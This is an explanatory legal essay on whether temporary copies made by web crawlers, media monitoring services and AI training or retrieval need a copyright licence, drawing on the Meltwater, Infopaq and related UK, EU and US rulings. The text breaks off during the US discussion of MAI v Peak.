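# Temporary copies, fair use and AI: what the Meltwater rulings mean for copying web content without a licence

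## The copies made in crawling, training and monitoring

Copyright gives the owner of a text the exclusive right to copy it. A browser has to copy a newspaper article to display it, a search engine has to download the article to index it, and a developer who trains a language model on it copies it several more times. These copies last anywhere from a few moments to years. Lawyers disagree about which of them need the owner's permission, which in practice means a licence and usually a fee.

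An early set of rulings on that question came from litigation over Meltwater, a media monitoring company founded in Norway in 2001. Meltwater continually crawls publications and tells each client which items match its search terms. Its customers are mostly communications and public relations people who want to know when the press mentions them.

In Britain the Newspaper Licensing Agency (NLA), which the national newspaper publishers own and use to collect copying fees, wanted monitoring services to hold a new licence from September 2009 and their clients to hold another from January 2010. Meltwater denied needing a licence but agreed to take one on whatever terms the Copyright Tribunal, which settles disputes over licensing schemes, found reasonable, so a judge paused the claim against it. The English courts then decided only whether the clients needed a licence, with the clients' trade body,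 the Public Relations Consultants Association (PRCA), defending. In New York the Associated Press (AP), a news cooperative that more than 1,400 American newspapers own, sued Meltwater itself.

The rulings came in this order:

- 26 November 2010: the High Court of Justice, in *The Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd v Meltwater Holding BV* (2010), held that clients need a licence to receive and use Meltwater's reports.
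- 27 July 2011: the Court of Appeal, in *The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited v Meltwater Holding BV* (2011), upheld that decision but narrowed it to "most if not all" of the PRCA's members, since a report might now and then contain nothing that copyright protects.
- February and May 2012: the Copyright Tribunal set the terms. Its interim decision put clients' rates at about 40% below the NLA's proposal to begin with, according to Out-Law News, in *Proposed newspaper content licensing fees not wholly 'reasonable', Tribunal rules*. After the final decision Meltwater accepted that it would pay to sell on links and headlines, as Ponsford reported in *Aggregator agrees deal to pay for UK online news links* (2012).
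- 21 March 2013: the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, in *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc* (2013), rejected Meltwater's defence of fair use and held that it had infringed AP's copyright.
- 17 April 2013: the UK Supreme Court, in *Public Relations Consultants Association Limited v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Limited* (2013), concluded that clients who only read the reports on Meltwater's website need no licence. Before making any order it put the point to the EU Court of Justice, whose rulings then bound British courts.
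- 5 June 2014: the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd and Others* (2014), agreed. SCL's *CJEU Judgment* (2014), a note from the Society for Computers and Law, sums up the result: viewing a legally published web page does not infringe copyright.

The New York court rejected the fair use defence. The UK and EU courts held that readers did not need a licence for the copies on their screens and in their browser caches, but the service still did. These cases are often wrongly summarised as a split between American fair use and British licensing.

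### Six kinds of copy

The rulings make sense only with the copies kept apart, because different people make them and they last for very different times.

| Copy | What it is | Who makes it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch copy | The copy a crawler makes when it downloads a page | The crawler's operator | Until the operator has processed it, or longer |
| Stored copy | Text that an operator keeps in an index or training dataset | The operator or dataset builder | Until someone deletes it |
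| Working copy | Text in a computer's memory during training or while a model generates an answer | The developer or chatbot operator | Usually moments |
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training, which can sometimes reproduce training text | The developer | As long as anyone keeps the file |
| Output copy | Protected text in a monitoring report or an AI answer | The service, plus the recipient who saves it | Until someone deletes it |
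| Viewing copy | The copy on a reader's screen and in the browser cache | The reader | Until the reader leaves the page; in the cache, until other material overwrites it |

One of AP's articles in the New York case, "Modern pentathlon tightens anti-doping policy", had 75 words in four sentences. It reported that the sport had adopted a "no needles" rule ahead of the 2012 London Olympics.

Meltwater's crawlers visited about 162,000 news sites in more than 190 countries every day. One of them downloaded the text of the pentathlon story (the fetch copy), sorted it into seven fields and queued it for indexing. The index (the stored copy) linked most of the words in a document to that document. The Court of Appeal described it as recording the position of every word in every article. In principle, such an index contains enough to reconstruct the article.

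Clients then searched the index, mostly through standing queries that ran automatically. For each match, Meltwater's software produced the headline with a link, up to 300 characters from the opening of the article, and about 140 characters around one of the client's keywords. That is a small fraction of an ordinary 500-word news story, but in the pentathlon story it covered all but three words of the first two of the four sentences.

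These excerpts are output copies. Meltwater made at least 22,297 of them for American clients from just 24 of AP's articles. Most clients got them by email every weekday, and clients could also log in to Meltwater's website to see all their reports from the previous seven months. In the British case, the PRCA conceded early on that clients needed a licence for the emailed reports, which stay on a client's hard drive until the client deletes them. The dispute was only about the viewing copy made when a client looked at a report on the website. Clicking through to the newspaper's own page made another viewing copy. The Court of Appeal stressed that these are the client's copies and not the ones Meltwater sends, so a licence for Meltwater would not automatically cover them.

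Suppose a developer collects the same story to train a language model. Much as before, the developer makes a fetch copy and then a stored copy, this time in a dataset, but the scale is different. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites a 2022 model from Google researchers whose training data held more than two billion documents, including four million books.

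For training, software converts the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It loads a batch of text into memory (the working copy), and the model, whose weights start out random, estimates how likely each possible next token is. The software compares that estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. For example, after "adopting a 'no needles'", it would make "policy" more likely. It does this for every token in the story except the first, which has nothing before it. The working copy is gone when the software moves on to the next batch.

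The weights remain after training. They contain no file with the pentathlon story in it, only billions of numbers that reflect patterns in the whole dataset, but those patterns can include verbatim text. The Copyright Office cites the computer scientist Murray Shanahan's example of a model that, given the words "Twinkle twinkle", will most likely continue with "little star", partly because that sequence turns up so often in what people write. The same could plausibly happen with news agency stories, since many papers print the same wording. Meltwater found AP's 33 articles on roughly 1,200 websites. If a chatbot reproduces the pentathlon story for a user, that is an output copy. Whether the weights themselves legally count as a copy is a separate, contested question.

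A chatbot with live retrieval can use a news story without changing the model's weights. When a user asks whether pentathletes may have injections, the system searches the web, fetches the story (or uses a stored copy from a search index) and places a working copy of the text in the model's input next to the question. The model then writes an answer, which may paraphrase or quote the story, and the user reads it on a screen. The working copy only needs to last until the answer is written, unless the operator caches the page or keeps a log of the conversation.

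Retrieval is much closer in function to Meltwater's service than training is. It turns a current article into a short account for someone who searched for the subject and may never visit the newspaper's site. The Copyright Office lists retrieval separately from data collection, training and outputs as a point at which copying can occur.

### The reproduction right, on paper and on screen

The relevant right is the reproduction right, the owner's exclusive right to make or authorise copies. In EU law, Article 2 of Directive 2001/29 covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent reproduction, "by any means and in any form", of a work or any part of it. Under the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, copying includes electronic storage and explicitly covers copies that are transient or incidental to some other use. The Act applies to the whole work or any "substantial part", and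 British courts judge whether a part is substantial by quality rather than length, so a couple of sentences from a news story can be enough.

American law gives owners similar rights to reproduce a work, distribute copies, perform or display it publicly and make derivative works. A claimant has to prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original elements of the work, which do not include facts. Anyone may report that modern pentathlon has banned needles, and AP's copyright covered only the way it reported this. Meltwater did not dispute that it had taken protected wording, so the New York case depended on its defences.

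Reading a work has never required the copyright owner's permission. Lord Sumption, who wrote the UK Supreme Court's judgment, gave the example of a pirated book, whose reader does not infringe copyright even though the seller may. Similarly, in the old press cuttings trade, an agency needed a licence to make the paper copies it sent out, but its clients did not need one to receive and read them.

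When someone reads a web page on a screen, though, their computer makes copies. It puts one on the display, and the browser saves another in a cache on the hard disk. Lord Sumption noted that the internet could not cope with its traffic without this caching. The reader doesn't intend to copy anything, but a right that extends to temporary copies covers both, so reading, which needed no permission on paper, seemed to need it online. The European Commission had anticipated this problem. In a 1995 consultation paper, it asked whether the right should apply to the ordinary use of computers, even to loading a work into main memory.

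The NLA's claim against Meltwater's clients therefore followed from the text of the law, if no exception applied. But the UK Supreme Court pointed out that accepting the claim could make millions of ordinary people liable simply for coming across a page that somebody else had uploaded unlawfully.

### Closed lists and an open defence

Every copyright system allows some copying without a licence. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, lets states permit copying in "certain special cases", as long as it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. The EU and the UK have done this with closed lists, in which the legislature names the kinds of copying that need no licence and the conditions for each. Courts can interpret these lists but cannot add to them.

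The PRCA faced this problem with fair dealing, a British exception for purposes such as criticism, review and reporting current events. The Court of Appeal found that the clients were doing none of these, and a judge could not have applied the exception just because media monitoring was a useful service.

The United States has specific exceptions too, but it also has fair use, which is open-ended. The statute lists purposes such as criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value. No single factor is decisive, and the party that copied bears the burden of proof. A court can therefore excuse a kind of copying that Congress never considered, but a company often learns whether its copying was fair only after someone has sued.

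How long a copy lasts also matters less in the US. The Copyright Office concluded that companies presumptively infringe when they copy works into training data, as Data Privacy and Security Insider reported in *Generative AI Training May Not Qualify for the Fair Use Defense* (2025). Discarding the data after training does not change the infringement analysis, the Office added, according to Cline Williams' *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On that view, companies would have to rely on fair use. The Office's views are not binding law. It published them in a "pre-publication" version, and even a final one could at most persuade judges, as Lowenstein Sandler notes in *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026).

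In the EU and the UK, by contrast, whether a copy needs a licence can depend on how long it lasts. Article 5(1) of the 2001 directive exempts certain temporary copies that a technological process makes to enable a lawful use. The UK added this exception to its 1988 Act as section 28A in 2003. Before the Meltwater cases reached it, the EU court had divided the exception into five conditions in a dispute over Infopaq, a Danish monitoring service whose process involved four copies of each article.

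## Infopaq and the five conditions for a free temporary copy

Infopaq sold summaries of articles from Danish newspapers and magazines. Customers chose the subjects, software found the relevant articles, and writers summarised them in an email to the customer. In 2005 Danske Dagblades Forening (DDF), the association of Danish daily newspaper publishers, learned that Infopaq was scanning papers without permission. Infopaq sued for a declaration that it did not need permission, lost, and appealed to the Danish Supreme Court. That court sent thirteen questions to the EU court, then called the Court of Justice of the European Communities, which answered in *Infopaq International A/S v Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009).

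Both sides agreed that Infopaq could have done the job by hand without permission. An employee could read every paper, pick out the articles that contained a search word and note the word's position on a cover sheet for the summary writers. The dispute arose only because software has to copy an article to search it.

Infopaq's staff cut the spines off the papers and fed the loose pages into a scanner. Four copies followed:

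1. **Scanned image.** The scanner made an image file of each page.
2. **Searchable text.** Character-recognition software turned the image into a text file, and the system deleted the image.
3. **Extract file.** Wherever a search word appeared, the software recorded the publication, section and page, how far into the text the word came (as a percentage), and the word itself with the five words on either side. The system then deleted the text file.
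4. **Printout.** Infopaq printed these details on a cover sheet. One sheet, for the telecoms company TDC, pointed to page 3 of *Dagbladet Arbejderen* and gave the extract "forthcoming sale of the telecommunications group TDC, which is expected to be bought". (It is slightly over eleven words in English translation.)

The court held that the image and the text file could be free, as long as the system deleted them automatically. It did not know enough about the extract file to decide, so it left the Danish court to check whether a person had to choose to delete it. The printout could not be free, because nothing in Infopaq's process destroyed the paper and whoever had the sheet could keep it as long as they liked. That one copy made the whole process unlawful without the publishers' consent.

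The Danish Supreme Court then asked about the same process without the printing. In *Infopaq v DDF* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the other three copies could meet the conditions it had not examined the first time. This was a concession to monitoring companies, which could scan entire newspapers without a licence if all the copies then disappeared automatically.

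It came too late for Infopaq, which had printed its extracts. Wolters Kluwer's *Infopaq-case finally decided after eight years* reports that the Danish Supreme Court ruled for the publishers in 2013. Infopaq had wanted to challenge Infomedia, a competitor owned by Danish newspaper groups, but ended up handing its Danish business to Infomedia. A Stockholm court had decided a similar dispute in Infopaq's favour in 2008, before the EU court ruled.

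### Eleven words as a protected part

Copying an extract requires an exception only if the extract contains something that copyright protects. The 2001 directive covers reproduction "in part" without defining the phrase. The court took its definition from EU directives on software, databases and photographs, which protect a work only if it is the author's own intellectual creation. It held that the same test applies to each part of a work. Single words are never protected, but an author can be creative in choosing and ordering them, so the court did not rule out protection for "certain isolated sentences, or even certain parts of sentences". National courts have to decide whether a particular eleven-word extract qualifies.

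The TDC extract looks like a weak candidate for protection, since that sale is hard to report very differently. But Infopaq took a new extract each time a search word appeared, and the court noted that several extracts from one article could add up to long passages. The Danish Supreme Court ruled against Infopaq because its process occasionally produced a protected extract.

For snippet services, this means that no length is safe. A company that generates thousands of extracts automatically can't have a lawyer read each one, so in practice it needs either a licence or an exception that covers all of them. Meltwater's extracts were also much longer than Infopaq's, since the text taken from an article's opening could run to around 50 English words.

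### The five conditions

Article 5(1) exempts temporary copies that are "transient or incidental" and "an integral and essential part of a technological process". Their sole purpose must be to enable either transmission in a network by an intermediary or "a lawful use", and they must have "no independent economic significance". The court divided this into five conditions and held in paragraph 55 of the 2009 judgment that a copy must meet all of them to be exempt. It interprets the conditions strictly because Article 5(1) is an exception to the owner's general right.

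The UK Supreme Court later pointed out that the list only paraphrases Article 5(1), that the conditions overlap, and that courts should read them together. Courts have since applied the conditions to AI datasets.

**The copy must be temporary.** The Infopaq rulings contain no separate test for this. The UK Supreme Court thought that "transient" simply explains what "temporary" means. Infopaq's scanned image is temporary because the system deletes it once the text file exists, but Meltwater's emailed reports are not, because clients can keep them indefinitely.

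**It must be transient or incidental.** Under paragraph 64 of the 2009 judgment, a copy is transient only if it lasts no longer than the process needs and the process then deletes it without human intervention. The court reasoned that a person who has to choose to delete a file may never do it. So the text file passes if deletion is built into the system, but the printout fails. A text file that staff deleted by hand every evening would presumably fail too, even though it lasted only a few hours.

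This rule is about how a copy ends. In DDF's case, the court said in paragraph 32 of the 2012 order that a person may start the process, for example by feeding pages into a scanner by hand. The court added in 2014 that a person may also stop it, as a reader does by leaving a web page, provided the system then deletes the copy.

"Incidental" covers some copies that last longer than transient ones. As IPKat's *CJEU says that you can keep browsing the internet* (2014) explains, an incidental copy has no existence or purpose independent of the technological process. Browser cache copies qualified as incidental, although they remain after the reader has left the page.

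**It must be an integral and essential part of a technological process.** Under paragraph 30 of the 2012 order, the copying must happen entirely within the process, and the process must be unable to "function correctly and efficiently" without it. Infopaq's scans passed because software can't search paper. DDF objected that people can write summaries without copying anything. The court replied that the writing happens after the process has finished, so it doesn't affect what the process needs. That answer makes the condition easier to meet, since a company can define the process as the automated search and ignore the manual alternative. But if Infopaq had also kept an archive of every text file in case a customer asked for an old article, the archive would have failed this condition, because the keyword search works without it.

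**The copy's sole purpose must be transmission by an intermediary or a lawful use.** Transmission covers, for example, the copies that routers make as they pass data along. Neither Infopaq nor the pubs in the next case could rely on that, so both depended on "lawful use".

The key ruling is *Football Association Premier League and Others v QC Leisure and Others* (2011). It concerned British pubs, including Karen Murphy's, that used foreign satellite decoders to show Premier League matches without the league's authorisation. The decoder's memory and the television screen briefly held successive fragments of the broadcast, including protected material such as the league's anthem and opening video. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that even these fragments are copies if those present at any one moment together contain original expression.

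Paragraph 168 of that judgment says a use is lawful if the rightholder has authorised it or if the law does not restrict it. Neither EU nor UK law restricted simply receiving a broadcast and watching it in private, so the use was lawful without the league's permission. If "lawful" meant "licensed", the exception would mostly have excused people who already had permission. The UK Supreme Court noted that in 1998 the EU's Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, had proposed making unauthorised copying unlawful wherever it amounted to consuming the work, and that the legislature did not adopt the proposal.

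The pubs still needed authorisation to show the matches to customers, because that was a communication to the public, which is a separate right. According to the UK Supreme Court, this did not affect the temporary copies, because Article 5(1) deals only with the reproduction right. A service can therefore need a licence for what it does with the content even if it needs none to make the copy.

Infopaq met this condition by the same reasoning. The publishers had not authorised the summaries, but neither EU nor Danish law restricted writing them. Streaming a pirated film does not meet it, for reasons that depend on the three-step test below.

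**It must have no independent economic significance.** Temporary copies are meant to make the use of a work more efficient, so the court accepted in paragraphs 48 and 49 of the 2012 order that they can raise profits or cut costs. But the gain from the copy must not be "distinct or separable" from the gain that comes from the lawful use. Infopaq's scans met this condition because they became valuable only when someone used the articles to write summaries.

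Under paragraph 52, a copy does not qualify if the person who makes it is likely to profit from exploiting the temporary copies themselves. Selling the text files to another monitoring company would be an obvious example. It is less clear whether copies qualify when a company's whole business depends on making them, as Infopaq's arguably did.

The court added that a copy also fails the condition if the copying changes the work, because the copying then helps people use something different. It did not explain how much change is too much. Infopaq's software turned page images into text and cut articles down to eleven words, yet the court still treated such a process as able to meet the condition.

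### The three-step test

Article 5(5) of the directive limits every exception in Article 5 to special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner. These limits repeat those in the Berne Convention, and lawyers call them the three-step test.

In the Premier League case, the court found in a couple of sentences that the copies satisfied the three-step test in Article 5(5) for the same reasons that they met the five conditions. Paragraph 56 of the 2012 order turned this into a general rule that copies meeting all five conditions also pass the test.

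This seems odd, because it makes the test redundant. The UK Supreme Court explained that Berne limits which exceptions states may create, and that the EU created Article 5(1) within those limits. The legislature had therefore already decided that this kind of copying was normal and reasonable. On this view, Article 5(5) still requires courts to read Article 5(1) as narrowly as its purpose allows, but it isn't a sixth condition.

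The Court of Justice of the European Union has not stuck to the shortcut. In 2014 it went through the three steps separately for the copies made in browsing. In *Brein v Filmspeler* (2017), the test changed the outcome. A Dutch seller called Wullems offered a media player with pre-installed add-ons, some of which linked to sites that streamed films without the owners' consent, and he advertised this as a selling point.

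The player made short-lived copies of the stream, much as the pubs' decoders had, and Wullems argued that the temporary-copy exception covered them. His case was plausible under the 2011 definition, since the viewers were only receiving and watching the stream. But the court held that judges must take the three-step test into account when deciding whether the law restricts a use. It found that buyers generally knew they were watching unauthorised copies and that this kind of viewing would usually reduce lawful sales, so the exception did not cover the copies.

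The 2012 rule is no longer safe to rely on in the EU, at least where the source is unlawful. Someone who knowingly copies from a pirate site can fail to qualify for the exception even if the copy lasts a fraction of a second and the system deletes it automatically.

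## Meltwater in the UK and EU courts

Mrs Justice Proudman heard the British case in the High Court in November 2010. Her ruling covered only Meltwater's clients, because the claim against Meltwater itself was on hold.

The NLA's licence for monitoring companies limited each extract in a report to 256 characters, excluding spaces, but Meltwater could send another extract each time the client's search term appeared. The link in the headline did not bypass paywalls.

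Meltwater had agreed to take that licence, so no British court ruled on whether its crawling and indexing infringed copyright. The case is therefore weaker authority on crawlers than people sometimes assume. With the emailed reports conceded, the Supreme Court had to consider only the reports that clients viewed on Meltwater's website.

### Headlines and short extracts

The PRCA first argued that the reports contained nothing that copyright protected. In response, the publishers called James Bromley, chief operating officer of the company that publishes the *Daily Mail*. He explained that specialist editorial staff, not reporters, usually write the headlines. They often propose several for a senior editor to choose from, and the paper occasionally adjusts the article to fit the headline. There are also courses in headline writing.

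Proudman accepted that writing headlines takes considerable skill. She held that some headlines are literary works in their own right, and that the others are part of the article beneath them. The Court of Appeal agreed. In English law a work is "original" if it originated with its author, and it does not have to be novel or have literary merit. This test goes back to a 1916 case about exam papers.

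Neither court said which headlines qualified for copyright protection. The parties had run searches on six terms, including "BP", "Olympics" and "NLA", and each side picked ten results for the judge. Proudman declined to rule on individual examples, but she had no doubt that many of the extracts contained protected expression, because the opening of an article sets its tone and draws the reader in.

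The PRCA objected that a judge who couldn't identify one infringing extract had no basis for finding that there were many. The Court of Appeal replied that the question was whether Meltwater's business was likely to make its clients infringe from time to time. With so many extracts from so many papers, some would inevitably be substantial enough to infringe. The same reasoning could help a publisher seeking a declaration over a chatbot that answers millions of questions, although a claim for damages would presumably still need actual examples.

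Fair dealing failed on other grounds besides the statute's list of permitted purposes. The reports did not name the journalists, which the exception required them to do, and the Court of Appeal thought the copying was unfair anyway because it was commercial and encouraged clients to infringe.

### Why the lower courts thought browsing needed a licence

Proudman rejected the temporary-copy exception because she saw the copy on the client's screen as the product the client was paying for. She reasoned that the technology existed to produce this copy, and that a reader created it by choosing to open the page. She also thought that a use could not be lawful unless the reader had permission to make the copy. In her view, the exception was mainly for internet service providers and others who pass data along.

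The Court of Appeal reasoned that opening a web page is a voluntary human act, so the resulting copies are not part of an automatic process.

This reached well beyond media monitoring, because a client who followed Meltwater's link to an article on a newspaper's own free website also infringed, at least on the face of it. The NLA also argued that the client infringed because the newspapers' terms allowed only personal or non-commercial use. The PRCA answered that nobody can agree to terms they haven't yet seen. The Court of Appeal left the point open because it concerned contract, not copyright, so the NLA's argument could still be used against people who run crawlers.

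### What the Copyright Tribunal charged

The Copyright Tribunal set the fees while these rulings stood, so it assumed that Meltwater and its clients both needed licences. The NLA wanted £10,000 a year from Meltwater plus 5p for each link it sent a client, or a fixed annual fee from the client instead, according to *Ruling allows press to charge online news aggregators* (Ponsford, 2012). Meltwater, which had 2,230 paying clients in the UK, wanted nominal fees. It argued that the NLA's scheme would cost its clients about twice Meltwater's UK turnover.

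Meltwater's best point was that the NLA did not license Google at all, even though Google offered a similar service through Google News and Google Alerts. The Tribunal agreed that Google was using the material in exactly the same way. Out-Law News reported that the Tribunal thought a significant reason for the difference in treatment was "simply because the newspapers do not wish to take it on". The Tribunal concluded that the fees must not force Meltwater to cut the number of links drastically when Google faced no such pressure, but a case note on York University's website points out that the Tribunal did not conclude that Meltwater should pay nothing.

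The Tribunal also took into account that most newspapers let anyone read their sites for free, and that clients never click on many of the links they receive. It kept the rate per link but lowered the starting point for clients' fixed fees from £258 to £150, effective 2012. This seems to have left the NLA with about 8% of Meltwater's revenue, according to SCL's *Meltwater* (2012).

Both sides said they had won. Meltwater claimed that the ruling would save the monitoring industry £100m over three years, which is hard to reconcile with the NLA's estimate that the whole UK market was worth £10m a year. The parties then settled the remaining details, and in May 2012 the Tribunal approved their agreement as reasonable (Out-Law News, *Meltwater and Newspaper Licensing Agency agreement on licence terms for 'end user'*). Ponsford put the NLA's expected income at £1m to £1.5m a year and each side's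 legal costs at around £2m. In 2014 the Tribunal upheld the terms again when another monitoring service, Cutbot, challenged them, according to NLA media access (2014), as the NLA was later called.

Meltwater had tried to reduce the licence fee by offering a service with only headlines and links. The Tribunal held that its clients would need the same licence at the same price, because the fee was meant to give publishers a fair share of the revenue and did not depend on the amount of text. An AI company that negotiated on this basis could not expect a much lower fee because its answers quoted very little.

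### Lord Sumption's judgment

The lower courts had ruled before the EU court decided the Premier League case and the second Infopaq case, and Lord Sumption thought they could not have reached the same conclusion after those decisions. In paragraph 26 of the UK Supreme Court judgment he summarised the law in six propositions. Most of them restate the five conditions, and the last is that Article 5(5) imposes no further restriction on a copy that meets them. But he described the exception broadly, as applying to technological processes, "in particular the digital processing of data", and not only to copies made in transmission. The use that the copy enables, such as browsing, only has to be consistent with EU legislation on the reproduction right.

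The NLA's barrister, Robert Howe, argued that the exception covered only copies inside a network, such as those in routers. Lord Sumption called this "an impossible contention". The directive's preamble says that the exception should include browsing, which happens on readers' computers.

Howe also argued that cached copies were not temporary, because a reader could shut down the computer and leave the cache as it was, make the cache larger, or leave a page on the screen indefinitely. Lord Sumption accepted that these were possible, but considered them artificial ways to prolong an automatic process, none of which involved a decision to keep a copy. He reasoned that if they counted, the exception could never apply to browsing.

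In paragraph 31, Lord Sumption said the rules on duration are meant to separate people who use a computer to view something from people who use it to record it. A download or printout lasts until the user chooses to get rid of it, so whoever keeps one needs a licence, even if they discard it the next day.

The publishers warned that allowing people to view material without a licence would expose them to large-scale piracy that was hard to detect. Lord Sumption replied that reading a pirated book had never infringed copyright, and that the EU had never thought this inconsistent with strong protection for authors. He added that owners could still sue whoever uploaded the material, who was more obviously at fault. Meltwater would also still need a licence to put protected material on its website or to make lasting copies.

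The NLA had set Meltwater's £10,000 fee on the assumption that it would supply only clients with their own licences. The High Court of Justice noted in 2010 that the NLA had already asked the Tribunal for a higher fee if clients turned out not to need licences. Lord Sumption did not decide the point, but he thought it very likely that Meltwater's fee would be substantially higher. He preferred charging one large fee to the company that puts the material online to collecting tiny sums from hundreds or even millions of readers. The ruling may therefore have shifted licensing costs to Meltwater more than it reduced them.

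### The EU court's answer

The UK Supreme Court asked the EU court only about the first three of the five conditions: whether the copies were temporary, transient or incidental, and integral to a technological process. It considered the other two, lawful use and economic significance, already clear. The EU court ruled in 2014 without an Advocate General's opinion. Because the questions left out economic significance, the ruling offers little direct help to a company that wants to know whether its own commercial copying has independent economic significance.

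The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the copies met all three conditions, but its reasoning differed slightly from Lord Sumption's. He thought cached copies were both transient and incidental, while the court treated screen copies as transient and cached copies as incidental. The court considered it irrelevant that a browser could work without a cache, because it would work much less efficiently.

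The court then applied the three-step test, looking at who else in the chain needs permission rather than how much money publishers lose when people read without a licence. Under paragraph 57, reproduced in IPPT's *On-screen and cached copies when viewing a website* (2014), a website publisher who makes a work available to readers must have the copyright owner's authorisation, because doing so is a communication to the public. Under paragraph 61, viewing a website is a normal exploitation of the works on it, so the copies that viewing requires can't conflict with that exploitation.

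When a client looked at a monitoring report, the website publisher was Meltwater. The reasoning that freed the client depended on Meltwater being licensed.

### Pirated sources and platforms' servers

In their commentary on the UK judgment, *Public Relations Consultants Association Ltd v The Newspaper Licensing Agency Ltd*, the lawyers Stickler and Hopkins (2013) expected the ruling to protect people who streamed pirate videos without downloading them. Their reading of Lord Sumption's propositions was reasonable, but the EU court's 2017 ruling in *Filmspeler*, on a media player with links to pirate streams, showed that it was too generous.

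The two rulings can be reconciled, because Lord Sumption was worried about people who come across an unlawful copy by accident, while *Filmspeler* was about people who bought a device that its seller advertised as a way to find such copies. But his view that Article 5(5) never adds a restriction no longer holds in full after *Filmspeler*, which UK courts had to follow because Britain was still in the EU in 2017.

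A developer that downloads books from a site it knows to be a pirate library is in a similar position to the buyers of the player. The law is less clear when a crawler collects billions of pages, some of them unauthorised reposts. The operator knows that some of the pages must be unauthorised but not which ones, and *Filmspeler* did not deal with such general knowledge.

A more recent opinion concerns copies on a company's own servers. Under Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, platforms that host users' uploads must try to get authorisation from copyright owners to show the uploads to the public. A dispute involving Austro-Mechana, an Austrian collecting society for music, raised the question whether these platforms also make copies when they store the uploads, in which case the reproduction right would also apply.

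On 26 March 2026 Advocate General Emiliou advised the court that they do. Rosati (2026) reports in *AG Emiliou advises CJEU to rule that OCSSPs' authorization under Article 17* that he considered it irrelevant in principle that the copies are incidental to showing the content. In his view, the temporary-copy exception did not apply because the copies on the servers are not temporary. He limited these views to platforms of this type and to the copies on their servers.

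Emiliou did not think platforms should have to get permission twice, though. In his view, an authorisation under Article 17 also covers the stored copies, so they require no separate permission, as *Technisch noodzakelijke serverkopieën bij platforms zijn reproducties* (2026), on the Dutch site IE-Forum, puts it in its headline. This is close to Lord Sumption's preference for one licence that covers everything. Users also benefit from the platform's licence.

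The opinion is advice that the judges need not follow, and it isn't about AI. Rosati thinks it is correct and that its point about incidental copies is also useful for the debate over whether AI models memorise their training text. I think the safer inference is about datasets.

A developer cannot defend a stored collection of articles by calling it a technical step towards something else, because the exception covers only temporary copies.

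### Is a crawler like a reader?

Someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen is in much the same position as Meltwater's clients. The copies made for viewing need no licence, even if the answer contains a paragraph that the operator had no right to show. Printing the answer or pasting it into a document counts as recording it, not just viewing it. The browsing rule does not cover the copies that the operator stores or outputs, just as it did not cover Meltwater's.

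A developer might still claim the reader's exemption for its own crawler, and the argument has some merit. Lord Sumption's propositions cover data processing and do not require a person to look at the result. Infopaq's scans could be exempt even though software did the searching. The publisher's objection does not make a use unlawful, and a commercial motive does not rule out the exception. It also does not matter that someone chose to start the crawler, since readers choose which pages to open.

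On this argument, a program that loads an article into memory, adjusts a model's weights slightly and discards the text has viewed the article without recording it. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, supports the claim that the article is not recorded. He argues that training is not reproduction as such, because it "encodes statistical patterns rather than fixing protected expression", though he would welcome more evidence about the technical steps.

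AI developers usually download the text first and keep it in a dataset until someone decides to delete it. Under Lord Sumption's test, that is recording, even if each article later passes through memory only briefly. His comparison with paper doesn't help developers either, because the agency that made press cuttings needed a licence even though the people who read them did not.

A developer that actually discarded each page at once would have a stronger case, but it would still have to show that training is a lawful use, which for Lord Sumption meant a use consistent with the reproduction right. If the finished weights contain a copy of the article, the working copies helped to make another reproduction, and the argument fails unless another exception covers that reproduction. If the weights contain no copy, the developer can say that it only learned from the article, which copyright does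 not restrict. Comparing training to human reading does not settle whether the weights contain a copy.

Another difficulty for AI developers is the condition that temporary copies have no independent economic significance. Meltwater's clients met it because the only value they got from the copies came from reading the reports on screen. A developer ends up with a model that it can sell for years. It could argue that the value comes from the training and not from the temporary copies, much as Infopaq's profits came from its summaries. The Meltwater rulings don't settle this question.

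The argument works best for a chatbot that fetches a page to answer one question and then deletes the page automatically. The copies it makes to fetch and process the page look a lot like Infopaq's scans. A cache of pages for future questions would be much harder to defend, because the operator decides what to keep and can use it for other purposes, whereas a reader doesn't have that control over a browser's cache. If the answer repeats protected sentences from the article, the operator is making them available to the public, as Meltwater's website did, and needs permission even if every copy made to produce the answer was exempt.

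## Meltwater in the US court and news monitoring after it

A copy that lasts a fraction of a second may not count as a copy in the US, although it does in the EU and the UK, where Infopaq and Meltwater's clients had to rely on an exception. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed", which requires it to be stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate the work "for a period of more than transitory duration". A company whose copies are too brief to meet that definition does not need to argue fair use. The statute does not specify how long "transitory" is.

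### When a copy is too brief to count

In *MAI Systems Corp. v. Peak Computer, Inc* (Brunetti, 1993), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, gave an early ruling on whether loading software into memory makes a copy. Peak repaired MAI's computers for clients. To find a fault, its technician switched on the computer, which loaded MAI's operating system into memory, and then read the error log. MAI's licences let its customers run the software but did not cover outside repairers, so Peak infringed if loading the software made a copy. The court held that loading did make a copy, because the software stayed in memory stably enough for the technician to read the log. It acknowledged that it had found no earlier case specifically holding this.

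On a broad reading, almost any working copy counts. The Copyright Office came close to that view in 2001, when it suggested that a copy counts unless it is too brief for anyone to copy, perceive or communicate.

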